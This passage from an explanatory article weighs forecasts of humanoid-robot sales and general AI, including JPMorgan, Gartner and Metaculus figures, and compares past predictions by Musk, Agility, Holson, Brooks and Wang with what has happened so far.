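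JPMorgan's forecast of 60,000 sales in 2026 will be the first that can be checked, but the result may depend on whose count is used. If Counterpoint's estimate of 22,000 for the first half of the year is right, sales would have to speed up a lot in the second half to reach 60,000. They should reach it easily if the Chinese industry body's count of more than 40,000 is right.

Some forecasts are already implausible given how many robots manufacturers are expected to ship. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030, which would require about 13 million robots. Even if JPMorgan's forecast is right, manufacturers will ship only about 3 million humanoids worldwide, for all uses, from 2026 through 2030.

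Gartner, a research firm, predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in production-stage manufacturing and supply-chain work by 2028. This prediction and JPMorgan's forecast could both be right if most humanoids go to shows, shops and laboratories, or if a few companies buy very many. Gartner's number is more useful for judging whether humanoids can do industrial work, although people will disagree about when a pilot becomes production.

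#### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions that anyone can submit. Two of its questions about general AI might seem to show how far robots lag behind. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

The earlier milestone requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human), interpret ambiguous sentences, do well in school mathematics and learn an old Atari game, none of which involves a robot. The later one requires a system to use a suitable robot body to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The system must also pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

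Part of the gap of about four years comes from the harder Turing test and part from requiring everything at once, so the gap doesn't measure the delay in robotics. If the long Turing test and the model car each had an independent 50% chance of being done by 2030, the chance of both would be 25%, and the median date for the pair would fall after 2030 even though the median for each was 2030. The two questions also attract different forecasters. The car is a single task that a team could train for specifically, so success wouldn't show that robots were ready for many jobs.

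### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Few of these predictions can be checked yet, and of those that can, some were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Musk's robotaxi forecasts for 2020 and 2025 were wrong, and GXO's humanoids have not paid off as fast as Agility promised. But robots completed almost all of Benjie Holson's household challenges much sooner than he expected.

Holson underestimated how fast developers could get a robot to do a chosen task, while Musk and Agility overestimated how soon machines would be widespread or profitable. This may be a pattern, though there are too few cases to prove it. Brooks similarly warns in his January scorecard that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds and that people often confuse them. A roboticist's opinion is probably more reliable about what the next model will do in a laboratory than about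 how many factories will be using it in 2030.

Wang's forecasts mainly show how uncertain he is. In August he gave a range of 2028 to 2036 without probabilities, so almost any outcome in those years would have fitted it. He then moved the early end by ten months, largely because of one model that had been out for less than six weeks, and another release could just as easily move it again.
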